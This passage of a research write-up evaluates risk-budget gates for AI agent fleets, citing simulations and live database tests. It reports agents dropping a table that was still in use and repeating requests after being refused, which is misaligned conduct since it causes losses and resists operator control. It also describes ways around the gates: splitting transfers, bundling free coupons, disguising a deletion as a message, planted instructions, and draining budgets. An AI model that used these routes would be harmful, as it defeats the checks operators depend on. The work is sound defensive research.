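The ledger is safe, but it leaves about half of the tolerance unused. When full, it has charged 52% of the value of all orders, but the average loss is only 25%, so actual losses reach 0.25/0.52 = 48% of the tolerance. Above-average and below-average losses largely even out over dozens of orders, but the ledger charges each order as though its loss will be above average.

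A circuit breaker, which stops the whole fleet once observed losses reach the limit, avoids that waste. It stopped the fleet at 1.03 times the tolerance when losses were known immediately, but at 2.2 times when they were known 50 time steps late, which is hardly better than having no shared limit. A company that discovers lost records weeks later would have the same problem.

### Charges that are too low

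Halving every charge made the fleet exceed its tolerance in 32% of runs. The halved charge of 26% is barely above the average loss of 25%, so a full ledger now corresponds to average losses of 96% of the tolerance, and ordinary bad luck can push losses over it. Doubling the budget instead admits the same orders, and the fleet then exceeded the tolerance in 33% of runs. Charges four times too high were safe but let through only 5% of the proposed value. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler conclude that doubtful charges should err on the high side, since an operator notices blocked work but not a ledger that is too low.

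A common cause can make every charge wrong at once. In another version of the simulation, the event that triggers the buying also makes the goods hard to resell, so the company recovers only 25% of the price instead of 75%. The average loss is therefore 75% of an order, well above the 52% charge. The fleet exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs, while the ledger showed a total within the limit.

Raising the charges during the event helped only if done almost immediately. With a delay of five time steps, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance. A delay of ten steps was no better than not raising them, because by then the agents had already spent the budget at the old charges.

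A budget in probabilities remains valid even when violations occur together, but a common cause can also make the amounts it deducts for each step too low. If a faulty update makes every migration five times as risky, the ledger still deducts only 0.5% for each.

Such common causes also appear in records of agent runs. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 35 planted instructions in the AgentDojo records, each of which had reached agents in at least 20 runs with different tasks. On average, 84% of the runs that shared an instruction produced the same outside effect, such as a payment or a message, and the lowest share for any instruction was 48%. In 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the effects depended mainly on the task rather than on the individual agent. Both sets of records come from benchmarks that give many agents the same situation, so they don't show how often common causes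 arise in a real company.

### Splitting one action into many

In the fleet simulation, attackers who controlled some of the purchasing agents split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces below the individual limit. The whole amount went through when there was no shared ledger, but only $459,000 did when there was one, however finely they split it. The ledger charged 52% of each order's value against a $250,000 budget, so it could allow at most $481,000 in orders. Capping each agent at 5% of the budget reduced the amount they moved to $200,000, even with 40 agents working together.

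A ledger can bring the loophole back if it exempts small actions. Chen tested a customer-service agent with a budget of 500 units. A $500 refund carried a charge of 675, so the gate refused it. But coupons of up to $50 were free, and ten of them gave away the same $500 at no charge. The remedy was to add up everything paid to the same customer within a certain period. If E is the total in dollars, the charge is:

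1.5 × (E − 50), or zero if E is at most 50

Ten coupons now carry the same charge as the refund, 675. But a gate that approves them one at a time would let seven through, for a charge of 450, before refusing the eighth. Chen therefore has the gate calculate the charge for the whole bundle before it approves the first coupon. This works only if the gate can detect in advance that more coupons will follow.

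An agent can also disguise an action instead of splitting it. When a command to delete a database table arrived through a general-purpose tool, an early version of the gate counted it as an ordinary outside message (230 units) instead of a deletion (1,000 units) and let it run. A later version reads the command before assigning units. Chen tested this on a few prepared cases, which cover only a small part of what a database command can do.

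### What happens when the budget runs out

Chen also ran the clearest live test of a refusal. Three models (GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1) worked on a real database in a test environment. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but wasn't, and the other was to clean up old rows. Chen ran each combination of model, task and setting five times, for 150 runs in total.

In this test, the budget in effect either blocked or allowed one dangerous action, dropping the table. That action would have used about 6,359 units, so with a budget of 500 the gate could never have approved it, and it prevented the loss in all 30 runs. A ban would have had the same effect. With a budget of 6,500, the two GPT models each dropped the table in all five runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of its five. In its other three runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 didn't request the action.

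A larger test on 360 recorded runs showed the same jump. At budgets up to 6,250, the gate never let a destructive action through. At 6,500, it let one through in 53% of the runs, and the average loss was $947, not far below the average of roughly $1,075 without a gate.

The charge for dropping the table was almost five times the $1,350 loss assigned to it in the live test. When a loss is smaller than its charge, Chen doesn't return the difference to the budget, because the guarantee depends on cautious charges. The guarantee is that, with probability 1 − α, total losses never exceed total charges, provided that each charge has at most an α/T probability of being too small, where T is the number of steps. This condition splits a risk budget for errors in the charges evenly among the steps. With an α of 5% and 300 steps, each charge would have to be high enough in 99.98% of cases, and confirming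 that from experience would take about 18,000 cases without an error for each type of action. Chen hasn't yet tested whether the charges meet the condition.

After a refusal, the agents often kept asking, making an average of between 1.0 and 2.4 further requests that carried a charge. The model that persisted most in one task persisted least in the other, so an operator can't assume that a model that accepts refusals in one task will accept them in another.

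In the fleet simulation, most of the refused orders were in the rush. A budget equal to the company's tolerance let through all the routine orders before the price alert, but only 14% of the orders during it. The rush used up the budget, so routine work then stopped until the budget was renewed. An attacker could deliberately use up the budget to stop the company's other agents.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested two ways to keep ordinary work going:

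- **Separate accounts.** They limited each group of agents to 60% of the budget. When one group misbehaved, the share of an innocent group's orders that went through rose from 48% to 89%.
- **A limited number of approvals.** An approver could permit up to 50 further orders per period, recorded separately from the budget. This let through 93% of the orders after the rush and added $75,000 of losses that someone had knowingly accepted.

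The second result assumes that the approver's attention doesn't wear out, which Anthropic's test with paid reviewers gives reason to doubt.

Renewing the budget at fixed intervals also lets blocked work resume, but the company can then lose up to three times its tolerance over three periods without exceeding the limit in any of them. Attackers who spread their orders over three periods got 72% of the orders through. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found that a single budget for all three periods, set at 1.5 times the tolerance, either blocked ordinary work or made no difference. Risk can build up in the same way when an agent's risk budget starts afresh with every episode. If the agent can finish one episode and start another on the same job, a 1% budget per episode allows a risk of almost 10% over ten episodes.
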